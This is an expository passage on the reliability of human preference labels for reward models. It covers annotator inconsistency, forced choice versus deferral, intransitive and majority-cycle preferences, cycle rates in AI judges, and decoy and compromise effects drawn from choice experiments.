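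These types classify answers rather than the states behind them. If Tom had no view of the novelist's two responses, his forced answer would be a non-attitude. If he were undecided, his answer would probably be a constructed preference that depended on whether he was thinking about candour or kindness. Indifference has no obvious place in the scheme. If Tom were indifferent, he might answer at random and look just like someone with no view, although judging the responses equal is a view.

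The researchers propose four checks to tell the types apart:

- **Repetition:** the annotator judges the same item again later. Very different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- **Rewording:** the annotator judges an equivalent item in different words. A large change suggests a constructed preference.
- **Reordering:** the annotator sees the same pair the other way round. A change suggests that the annotator isn't judging carefully.
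- **Related items:** the annotator judges several items that involve the same value. Conflicting answers suggest that the annotator has no settled position on it.

None of these checks can detect whether two annotators mean the same thing by "helpful". Both annotators would pass even if one always rewarded information and the other always rewarded emotional support.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where someone had scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

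We can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from the 44 cases, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The classification also relied on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the cases involving values or personal taste. This pattern largely results from their method, which partly relied on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, although they take it as support for their scheme. Scores can also shift because a person uses the scale differently from day to day, which wouldn't affect a direct comparison between two responses.

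To study the effect of rewording, the team used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts were, in the team's judgment, the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

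### Did inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

In the paper, removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much each annotator's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of the same person's ratings. They didn't ask anyone to rate the same prompt twice.

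An annotator could score badly on this measure by being careful. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a plan for stalking a neighbour 95 will vary a lot within the theme, while someone who rates everything to do with privacy at 90 will look very consistent. This may help explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements, but another possibility is that stricter annotators react to the topic and more permissive ones to the details.

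The verdicts came from simulated panels of five annotators. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels included only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed with only the less consistent half. Some of the changes may therefore reflect how easily a majority of five can flip, whoever is on the panel. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would produce better reward models.

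Developers couldn't easily have screened these annotators in advance. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

### Weak preferences also vary

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people can be inconsistent and still have a preference. They say that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also think that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses reflect stable preferences. But they object to treating all variation as a sign of weak preference, since some annotators have no preference and others react to wording or order.

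But repetition is a weak test of which annotators have no preference. A person who picks A 75% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, compared with 50% for someone answering at random. Telling these two people apart reliably would take about 120 repeated pairs. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 per annotator, which is enough to find people who contradict themselves unusually often but not to distinguish a weak preference from none.

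Pooling many annotators doesn't solve the problem. The 68% agreement in the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is equally consistent with an 80% preference on every pair and with firm preferences on 36% of pairs and coin flips on the rest. Every label carries some information in the first case, but nearly two thirds carry none in the second. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in either case. Four answers would all match 41% and 44% of the time, respectively.

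Consistency doesn't prove that someone has a preference either. If Tom has no view about the novel and always picks the longer response, he will give the same answer every time. Reversing the order of the responses would expose an annotator who always picks the one on the left, but Tom would still pick the longer one.

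## Inconsistent and circular preferences under forced choice

Researchers can look for unreliable labels by asking an annotator the same question twice, or by checking whether the annotator's answers to different questions are consistent with each other. In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that people's preferences often become intransitive when they force themselves to choose between options they have no real way to compare. If so, making Tom choose between candid and kind responses could lead him to give contradictory labels, and letting him decline might make his remaining labels more consistent.

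### Counting contradictions

Suppose Nadia is choosing between three headsets, A, B and C. When she sees them two at a time, she picks A over B, C over A and C over B, which fits the ranking C, A, B. Then she sees all three together and picks B. This is a choice reversal, because she chose B even though C, which she had picked over B, was still available.

If Nadia picks A over B, B over C and C over A, her choices form an intransitive cycle. No ranking fits all three, even though she judged each pair only once. An annotator who sees each pair once can't reverse a choice, so cycles are the only way to detect contradictions among that annotator's labels.

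Economists often measure inconsistency with the Houtman–Maks index, the smallest number of choices we would have to delete for the rest to fit some ranking. Nadia scores 1 in both examples. In the first we would delete her choice from the full set, and in the second any one of her three answers. The index doesn't measure how bad a choice was, so Nadia would also have scored 1 if she had picked A, her second favourite, from the full set. A newer measure, the Swaps index, counts the better options a person passed over, so picking B scores 2 and picking A scores 1.

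### Headsets with and without a way out

Miguel Costa-Gomes and three colleagues, including Gerasimou, tested Luce and Raiffa's idea in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews with five headsets of similar price. Some were basic models from well-known brands, and others had better features but came from less familiar brands. Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

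At the end, each subject made a final choice from one of the menus, drawn at random, and one subject in four won the headset they chose. In the first experiment, winners who changed their earlier choice lost £4 of their £7 payment, but those who had deferred lost only £1. In the second, the losses were £6 and 50p out of £8. An undecided subject therefore had a reason to defer instead of guessing.

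About a third of the subjects who could defer did so at least once, and this group deferred at nearly half of the menus. Subjects in the first experiment could try the headsets on before their final choice, so deferring gave them useful information. But subjects deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they learned nothing new.

Across both experiments, 57% of the 128 subjects who had to choose never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of the 154 who could defer. If forced choice had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 2% of the time. Most people who contradicted themselves didn't do so often. The average Houtman–Maks index was 0.88 in the forced group and 0.65 in the group that could defer, whereas people choosing at random would have scored about 11 and 9, respectively.

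Subjects also filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find it to make decisions. The researchers compared the most decisive third with the most indecisive third:

| Share who never contradicted themselves | Decisive | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could defer | 72% | 78% |

Forced choice seems to have affected only the people who struggle to choose, as we'd expect if Luce and Raiffa were right. But each figure comes from only 40 to 57 people. Participants also answered the questionnaire after making their choices, so some may have called themselves indecisive because they had just found it hard to pick a headset.

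### How much of the difference is real?

Neither experiment produced a statistically significant difference on its own. The figures were 55% and 69% in the first, and 60% and 74% in the second. The gap was 14 percentage points both times, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers excluded 58 people who deferred even when a menu contained only one headset, along with a few who seemed to choose at random, but the result doesn't depend on these exclusions. With these people included, the figures are 56% and 72% (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022, *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"*).

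A more serious problem is that subjects who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Someone who defers at 24 of the 26 menus will almost certainly look consistent. To correct for this, the researchers used a measure proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten. They took the share of subjects who never contradicted themselves and subtracted the share of simulated subjects who never did so when choosing at random from the same menus.

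The correction subtracted almost nothing from the forced group's score, because someone choosing at random would complete all 26 menus without a contradiction less than once in two billion attempts. It subtracted about 10 percentage points from the score of the group that could defer. The corrected scores were 0.570 for the forced group and 0.609 for the deferral group, so the gap shrank from 14 points to about 4. With groups of this size, the margin of error for the gap is about 11 points.

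Selten's measure isn't a perfect correction either, because real subjects are much more consistent than random choosers. A rough alternative, dividing the Houtman–Maks index by the number of choices people made, gives about 3.4 inconsistent choices per hundred in the forced group and 2.9 in the unforced group. On either measure, unforced choices seem only slightly more consistent than forced ones, and much of the original gap seems to come from the unforced group making fewer choices. Letting annotators abstain would probably reduce the number of contradictions in their labels, but deleting labels at random would too.

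The difference also shrank as subjects gained experience. The odds that a forced subject made an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, while the other group didn't clearly improve. Ignoring everyone's first five decisions reduced the uncorrected gap from 14 points to 8. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) also found that people become more consistent with practice. In that study, 308 people saw the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% of them made choices that fitted a ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. Annotators make far more choices, but they keep seeing new responses, so they may not learn their preferences in the same way.

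### Pairs of options

Most of the headset menus contained more than two options, whereas annotators usually compare two responses. Cycles among pairs were rare in the first headset experiment, so the researchers ran another experiment in Alicante using only pairs. They designed six lotteries with the same average prize of €20 but different trade-offs, such as between a higher top prize and a better chance of a middling one. Subjects saw all 15 pairs.

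Cycles were much more common this time. Of the 100 people who had to choose, 21% avoided them, compared with 27% of the 150 who could defer. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of 14 percentage points. Among the people who could defer, 38% of those who deferred at least once avoided cycles, compared with 20% of those who never did. This doesn't show that deferring made people more consistent, because those who deferred made fewer choices and, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out, had selected themselves.

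Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three studies, including the headset experiments, in which free choices were more consistent than forced ones. Gerasimou worked on two of them, and Dohmen and Gerasimou's own experiment had no forced group. Overall, the evidence somewhat supports Luce and Raiffa, but the effect may be small, and it is weakest for the task most like an annotator's.

### Are anyone's preferences really circular?

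A single cycle is poor evidence that someone has circular preferences. There are eight ways to answer three pairwise questions about three options, and six of them fit a ranking, as *Measurements of Rationality* sets out. The other two are cycles, so someone who answered by flipping a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

People who know what they want also produce cycles if they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose Nadia prefers A to B and B to C, but has a one in five chance of answering each question wrong. She will produce a cycle if she gets only the question about A and C wrong, or if she gets that one right and the other two wrong. The probability of a cycle is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%.

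To separate slips from circular preferences, psychologists ask people about the same pairs many times. Tversky did this in 1969 with five gambles, in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. He thought some people ignore small differences in the chance of winning and go for the bigger prize, but pay attention to the chance when the difference is large. An annotator could do something similar with three responses, each slightly more accurate and less friendly than the one before. If she overlooks small differences in accuracy, she will prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, because each is friendlier than the next. But she may prefer the third to the first, because it is much more accurate.

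*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose answers suggested this pattern. Over five weeks, these students chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they picked it more than half the time, and concluded that five of the eight had circular preferences. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in his statistical test, and their corrected version gave a significant result for only one student.

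Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, also objected to the definition. They imagine a student who lets his adviser choose where to meet. Two thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Each building gives her a different ranking, so her choices look circular when combined across days, although her preferences are not circular on any of them.

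There is a limit to how strong a cycle of this kind can be. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If someone's choices always follow a ranking, even one that keeps changing, then:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The adviser's three probabilities of two thirds add up to exactly 2, the most that a mixture of rankings allows. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of rankings could produce these choices, even though they don't look circular, because the probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3, or 2.1.

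Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and many later experiments, and found violations no more often than the roughly 5% expected by chance. They concluded that people's preferences generally seem to be transitive, even when researchers choose the options to provoke cycles. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same test to people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and reports that their preferences are unusually unstable but not circular.

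Regenwetter and colleagues also warn against judging people by how many cycles they produce. If someone ranks 102 options and is consistent except about one pair, that slip creates one cycle when the two options are two places apart in the ranking and 100 when they are at opposite ends. The Houtman–Maks index is 1 in both cases. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) similarly criticised a numerical index of intransitivity, in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, for having no basis in a model of how people choose.

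The dispute continues. According to Ranyard and colleagues, later researchers used Bayesian methods, which compare how well the data support different models, on four replications of Tversky's experiment. They found strong evidence against the mixture of rankings for about a quarter of participants. Ranyard and colleagues think many of these people compare gambles one feature at a time, weighing the difference in probability against the difference in prize. The gambles were designed to produce cycles, so the proportion may well be lower for other choices. For annotators, it is safest to assume that most cycles come from slips or changing priorities, and that a minority of people may have circular preferences about some kinds of response.

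### Consistent annotators with a circular majority

A set of labels can be circular even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose a user asks how to request a pay rise, and three annotators rank a detailed response, a friendly one and a brief one:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| Luis | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |
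| Petra | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |

Maya and Petra prefer the detailed response to the friendly one. Maya and Luis prefer the friendly response to the brief one. But Luis and Petra prefer the brief response to the detailed one, so the majority preference is circular. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the 18th-century mathematician who described it. It has the same structure as the adviser's choices, with three people in place of three teaching days.

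Forced choice did not cause this cycle. All three annotators know what they prefer, so they would have no reason to abstain if they could. More labels from people like them wouldn't remove the cycle either, because none of the labels is a mistake.

Since single scores can't represent a cycle, the scores a reward model learns from these annotators depend on which comparisons the developer collects, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Suppose annotators compare the detailed response with the friendly one, and the friendly one with the brief one, but nobody compares detailed with brief. Each two-to-one majority gives a score difference of 0.69, so the detailed response scores 1.39 above the brief one. The reward model then predicts that 80% of annotators will prefer detailed to brief, when only a third do.

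The limit on the adviser's choices applies here too. If all annotators have consistent rankings, the three majorities in a cycle can't all be larger than two thirds. If every majority were 75%, at least a quarter of the annotators would need to have circular preferences themselves.

People can disagree a great deal without producing a majority cycle. If three annotators each ranked three responses at random, the majority preference would be circular in only one case in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that there must be a cycle if no response beats every other by a majority. But there can also be a cycle among the remaining responses when one response beats them all, and the majority's favorite is then still clear. A cycle may do little harm if it involves only poor responses. Some alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model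 can represent cycles.

### Cycles in labels of AI responses

Measurements of how often annotators' labels form cycles are hard to find. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, compiled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but reported cycle rates only for AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) says that human preferences can be intransitive, but that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

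One reason is that many datasets can't contain cycles. The largest source for *LFQA-HP-1M*, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, counts one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Since the scores are numbers, these preferences always fit a ranking, whatever individual readers thought. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT can't contain a cycle within one annotator's answers either, because the annotator has to put the responses in order. Many other datasets, including NVIDIA's, have only two responses to each prompt.

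The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the same limitation, but we can use it to estimate how many cycles noise alone would produce. If an annotator is equally reliable on every pair and has no circular preferences, the expected share of triples (sets of three responses) that form cycles is half the share of repeated answers that differ from the first answer. The overall agreement of 68% therefore implies cycles in 16% of triples. Agreement was 74% when participants had first rated one response much better and 59% when they had first rated it slightly better, which implies cycles in about 13% and 21% of triples, respectively.

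If participants instead had firm preferences on some pairs and guessed on the rest, the overall figure would be about 22%. These estimates may be too high, because some of the disagreements may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. They are also very uncertain, because there were only ten participants. Still, a developer who found cycles in 15% of one annotator's triples would have no reason to think the annotator's preferences were circular.

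Researchers have measured intransitivity directly in AI judges, mostly in older models. Jahan and colleagues found violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used a different set of responses and found rates of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a larger one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo was less transitive when it compared the output of similar models, and that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less transitive than GPT-4 Turbo throughout.

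An average cycle rate can hide large differences between prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, though the median document had none. In the worst case, 30% of triples formed cycles, which is more than coin flips would produce on average. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents, typically those whose summaries differed only subtly in quality. The paper concludes from this that the cycles aren't random noise, but a noisy judge would also make the most mistakes on those documents.

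These rates can't be used as estimates of human rates, because AI judges and people can be inconsistent for different reasons. Jahan and colleagues ran each judge three times at the setting that minimises randomness and took the majority verdict, which should have removed most random slips. Many of the remaining violations may come from judges favouring a response because of its position. For example, a judge that always picks the first response produces a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. The two judges with the highest violation rates also lost more accuracy than GPT-4o when the researchers swapped the order of the responses.

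An annotator who always picks the response on the left could produce cycles in the same way. Always picking the longer response never produces cycles, because it ranks the responses by length, so a dataset could be free of cycles and still have a strong bias towards long responses.

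## Decoy and compromise effects when more than two options are seen

Some preference comparisons come from rankings of several responses, as they did for InstructGPT, so a third response can influence which of two an annotator prefers. Splitting a ranking into pairs assumes that this doesn't happen. Marketing researchers have tested the same assumption on shoppers since the early 1980s by adding a third product to a pair and measuring whether choices between the first two change. They call such changes context effects.

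### Three effects on one chart

A chart of beers can show price falling from left to right and quality rising from bottom to top, so that moving right or up is an improvement. Beer A, at the lower right, costs $1.80 for a six-pack and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100. Beer B, higher up and further left, costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Neither dominates the other, because A is cheaper and B has the higher quality rating.

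Now suppose the shop adds a third beer on B's side of the chart. What happens to B depends on exactly where the new beer lies:

- **Attraction effect:** the new beer costs $3.00 and has a rating of 70, so it lies directly to the left of B. B dominates it, being cheaper and just as good. A doesn't, because A has a lower rating. Hardly anyone buys this decoy, but B gains share.
- **Compromise effect:** the new beer costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90, so it lies on the line from A through B, beyond B. No beer dominates another, but B is now the middle option, and it gains share relative to A.
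- **Similarity effect:** the new beer costs $2.65 and has a rating of 71, so it lies almost on top of B. People who care most about quality split between these two beers, and B loses more share than A.

The inferior Aiwa in Tversky and Shafir's CD player experiment acted like a decoy for the Sony, with waiting as the rival option.

All three effects conflict with the usual way of extending the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets. In this extension, which Luce proposed in 1959, each option's share is proportional to e raised to the power of its score:

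P(A chosen from A, B and C) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C))

The ratio of A's share to B's is e^(s(A) − s(B)), so it must stay the same whether or not C or any other option is offered. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The attraction effect can also break a weaker assumption called regularity, which holds that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reports that Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted. The similarity effect doesn't break regularity, since both existing beers lose share. The compromise effect may or may not break it, because the new beer takes some buyers from the middle one.

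Researchers test for the attraction effect in two ways. Some add a decoy to a pair of options and check whether the target, the option that dominates the decoy, gains share. Others always show three options and change which of the other two dominates the decoy. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) uses the second test, so an option shows the effect if people choose it more often beside its own decoy than beside its rival's. An option could pass this test and still be chosen less often than it would be with no decoy. Castillo points out that researchers have used the same name for two effects, only one of which breaks regularity.

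### The founding experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two attributes. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Students chose the decoy itself only 2% of the time. They had to choose an option, and allowing them to defer may change these effects.

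The target's gain depended on how the decoy was worse. The target gained 13 points when the decoy matched it on the target's strong attribute but was worse on its weak one, like the $3.00 beer beside B. It gained only 4 points when the decoy matched it on the weak attribute and was worse on the strong one, and 8 points when the decoy was worse on both. Making a decoy more extreme didn't increase its effect.

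In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) predicted the compromise effect before testing for it. He argued that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify, and that a middle option is easy to defend. He was later one of the three researchers who questioned the link between conflict and deferral.

In Simonson's main study, 372 marketing students chose among products described by two attributes. Across 11 products, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. For example, a $299 television had a 48% share when it was the middle option and 23% when it wasn't. Simonson counted nine of the 11 differences as statistically significant, although one of these was significant only at the 10% level.

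Two of the 11 cases are not independent of each other, because they were batteries competing only with each other, so one's gain was the other's loss. The middle position also did not always beat both ends. One mouthwash took 47% when it was in the middle, but 11% at one end of the range and 52% at the other, presumably because the rest of the set was unattractive in the 52% case.

The batteries also show that an unavailable option can affect choices. Students saw three batteries but learned that one at the end of the range was out of stock. The same two batteries were on sale each time, and the one next to the missing battery took 60% or 66% of choices, depending on which end the missing battery was at. Changing the missing battery therefore shifted their shares by 26 points. Students couldn't switch to the missing battery, so the similarity effect can't have hidden any of the change.

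Simonson also tested the attraction effect. A $1.90 beer took 31% of choices against a better one at $2.80. Its share rose to 43% with a decoy that it dominated, and fell to 19% with a decoy that its rival dominated. Averaged over two beers and two cars, the gain in share from a decoy was 17 points greater among students who had been told that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points stronger in this group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

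NVIDIA's annotators had to justify their choices too, but they saw only two responses at a time. If Simonson's result holds for text, asking annotators to rank several responses and give written reasons might increase the influence of decoys.

### When the options aren't numbers

Most experiments on the attraction effect described each product with little more than two numbers, so there is good reason to doubt that the effect holds for other kinds of options. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, looked for it with things people could see, taste or recognise. In one experiment, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink. Adding a diluted grape drink should have made the normal grape drink more popular, but the normal drink's share fell from 53% to 39%.

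Frederick and colleagues ran 19 experiments of this kind, with products such as jelly beans, hotel rooms and film sequels, and found no attraction effect in any of them. On average, the target lost about 6 percentage points and the decoy took about 6%, so the rival's share hardly changed. This fits a similarity effect, in which the new option takes its share from the one it resembles.

The researchers then varied only how they presented the options. In two experiments with gambles, they showed the chance of winning either as a number or as the shaded part of a wheel. In another experiment, they showed the picture quality of televisions either as a rating or as a photograph.

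| Experiment | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first experiment | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second experiment | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Numbers | 33% | 57% |
| | Photographs | 53% | 35% |

Across all their studies, Frederick and colleagues found the attraction effect in four of five cases where every attribute was given only as a number. They found it in two of five where a picture or description accompanied the numbers, and in none of 27 where at least one attribute had no number. They also failed to replicate five earlier experiments that had reported the effect with more realistic options. One of these, by Trueblood and colleagues, had reported context effects in judgements of size.

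One replication by Frederick and colleagues is especially relevant to chatbot responses, which are text. An earlier team had found the attraction effect when products had both quality ratings and verbal descriptions of what the ratings meant. Frederick's team reproduced the effect with the same materials, but it disappeared when they removed the ratings and kept the descriptions.

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports a similar pattern, with only 11 of 91 attempts reliably producing the effect, fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect much smaller.

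Huber and his colleagues replied that a decoy should matter when preferences are weak but have little influence on someone who clearly prefers one of the main options. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote this reply and regard it as a limitation of the research, because experimenters have studied the effect only when people are close to indifferent. The reply may explain some of the failures, but not the ones in the table. The wheels and photographs didn't give people firmer preferences overall, since in all three experiments the target's share without a decoy was closer to an even split with pictures than with numbers.

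If the reply is right, decoys would have the most influence when annotators can't decide between two responses, which is when forced-choice labels are already least reliable.

The attraction effect sometimes persists when options are shown as pictures. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments in which people chose from scatterplots. Two gave good evidence of the effect and one was inconclusive. People can compare quantities on a scatterplot much as they compare numbers. But *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) says it is still unclear why the effect occurs only in some domains.

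Asking people for numbers before they choose might restore the attraction effect. Frederick and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people choose between televisions shown in photographs and also rate the picture quality. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% among those who rated the pictures first, and had no significant effect among those who chose first. But people who estimated the chance of winning from the wheels before choosing a gamble showed no attraction effect. Many developers ask annotators to score responses as well as compare them, so it would be worth testing whether the order of the two tasks matters.

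### How the options are laid out

Both effects also depend on layout. Psychologists have presented the same kinds of choices with the information grouped either by option or by attribute. When people saw the options one by one, the attraction effect disappeared and the compromise effect reversed, so that options lost share by being in the middle.

An annotator reads one whole chatbot response and then the next, which is closer to the format that groups information by option. This is another reason to expect weak attraction effects in ordinary annotation. A form that lists every response's accuracy, then every response's tone, would be closer to grouping by attribute and might encourage both attraction and compromise effects.

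Sometimes a decoy hurts the option that dominates it, as the diluted grape drink did. Psychologists call this the repulsion effect. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* says the effect seems more likely when attributes aren't given as numbers, and reports some evidence that it depends on how the options are arranged on the screen. *Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction Effect* reports a complex mixture of attraction and repulsion when people judge what they see. So even if showing a worse version of a response has some effect, we can't assume it will help the better version.

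### Ethical choices

Annotators sometimes have to weigh one person's interests against another's, and these options can rarely be reduced to numbers. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, looked for attraction effects in ethical decisions. In one experiment, 51 students chose between plans for rescuing people after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B a 30% chance of saving 33. Each student faced such choices twice, once with a decoy that A dominated (a 40% chance of saving 22) and once with a decoy that B dominated (a 25% chance of saving 33).

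Most students gave the same answer both times. Others switched between A and B, picking either the plan that dominated the decoy both times or its rival both times. Of these switches, 84% followed the decoy when it was worse in one respect, compared with only 33% when both plans dominated it.

These plans were still pairs of numbers, so Hao and Lewis then used qualitative attributes. For example, they asked people which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, given each prisoner's motive and victim, and which laptop to choose when the laptops differed in price and in how well the manufacturer treated its workers. With 475 participants, they found attraction effects in some scenarios but not others. For the laptops, most switches were away from the option the decoy was meant to favor. In a further experiment with 456 participants, they widened the price differences, and about nine in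 ten switches between laptops were toward the option the decoy was meant to favor.

The overall effect in that last experiment was small. About 80% of pairs of answers were consistent, about 10% followed the decoy and about 5% went against it. Moving the decoy from one option to the other therefore changed each option's share by about 5 percentage points. Hao and Lewis suspect that some people remembered their earlier answers, because they gave both answers in one session. Telling people about dominated options in advance made no difference.

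People also disagreed about which option was the decoy. Hao and Lewis had assumed that robbing someone to buy medicine for a sick child was more forgivable than robbing someone to buy it for a sick parent. For someone who thinks the opposite, the intended decoy dominates the intended target. A simulation that used people's own rankings reproduced much of the variation between scenarios. The same problem would arise with chatbot responses. If one response is a longer version of another, it may dominate for an annotator who wants detail and be the decoy for one who values brevity.

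These results qualify Frederick and colleagues' conclusion by showing that the attraction effect can occur without numbers. But the options were still short labels such as "medium pollution", arranged so that people could easily see which was better. Dominance is harder to notice when the options are answers several paragraphs long.

### Choosing the middle without a preference

The compromise effect may depend on how people feel about their preferences as well as on the options. Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, argue that people are more willing to choose an extreme option when they feel they have a preference, or ought to have one, even if they have never thought about the product. They asked 87 students either to write about a decision that their values had strongly influenced or to list what they had drunk in the past day. The students then chose one of three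 free pens, which varied in smoothness and ink capacity. The middle pen was chosen by 65.9% of those who had listed drinks and 41.9% of those who had written about a decision.

Two other experiments used an imaginary product called a skimble, with meaningless attributes called "atmority" and "predorsity". Nobody could have had a preference about these, yet 73% of participants in one experiment and 85% in the other picked the middle skimble, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The share was again lower among participants who wrote about a decision (64% versus 82% in the first experiment, 81% versus 90% in the second), but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

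The evidence that the writing task had an effect is fairly weak, because the groups were small and most results were close to the threshold for significance. The experiments also had no condition with only two options, so they measured how often people chose the middle option, not how much being in the middle increased its share. The large majorities who chose the middle skimble are more convincing, although it was also in the middle of the page, which may have made people more likely to choose it.

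If annotators behaved like this, those with no opinion who were forced to choose among three responses would lean towards the middle one instead of adding random noise. An annotator who knows nothing about literary agents and sees a harsh, a balanced and a flattering response to the novelist might pick the balanced one. Instructions that encourage annotators to be decisive could then change which response wins, without giving anyone a better reason for choosing it.

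### How a third response can affect a label

None of the experiments above involved annotators. If annotators showed context effects, these would enter preference data most directly when a developer shows several responses together and then splits the answers into pairs.

Suppose 100 annotators split evenly between responses A and B. The developer adds D, a slightly worse version of B, and asks a similar group to pick the best of the three. If 40 pick A, 55 pick B and 5 pick D, the log-odds of A over B are ln(40/55), or −0.32. The reward model then learns to score B above A, even though annotators were evenly split without D. The table compares this attraction effect with other ways D could take the same 5%.

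| Effect of adding D | A | B | D | Log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D not shown | 50% | 50% | – | 0 |
| D takes equally from A and B | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 0 |
| D takes only from B (similarity effect) | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.11 |
| B gains from D's presence (attraction effect) | 40% | 55% | 5% | −0.32 |

Having annotators rank all three responses instead of picking one doesn't remove an attraction effect. The five who put D first then also say whether they prefer A or B, so the log-odds of A over B lie between −0.20, if all five prefer A, and −0.41, if all five prefer B.

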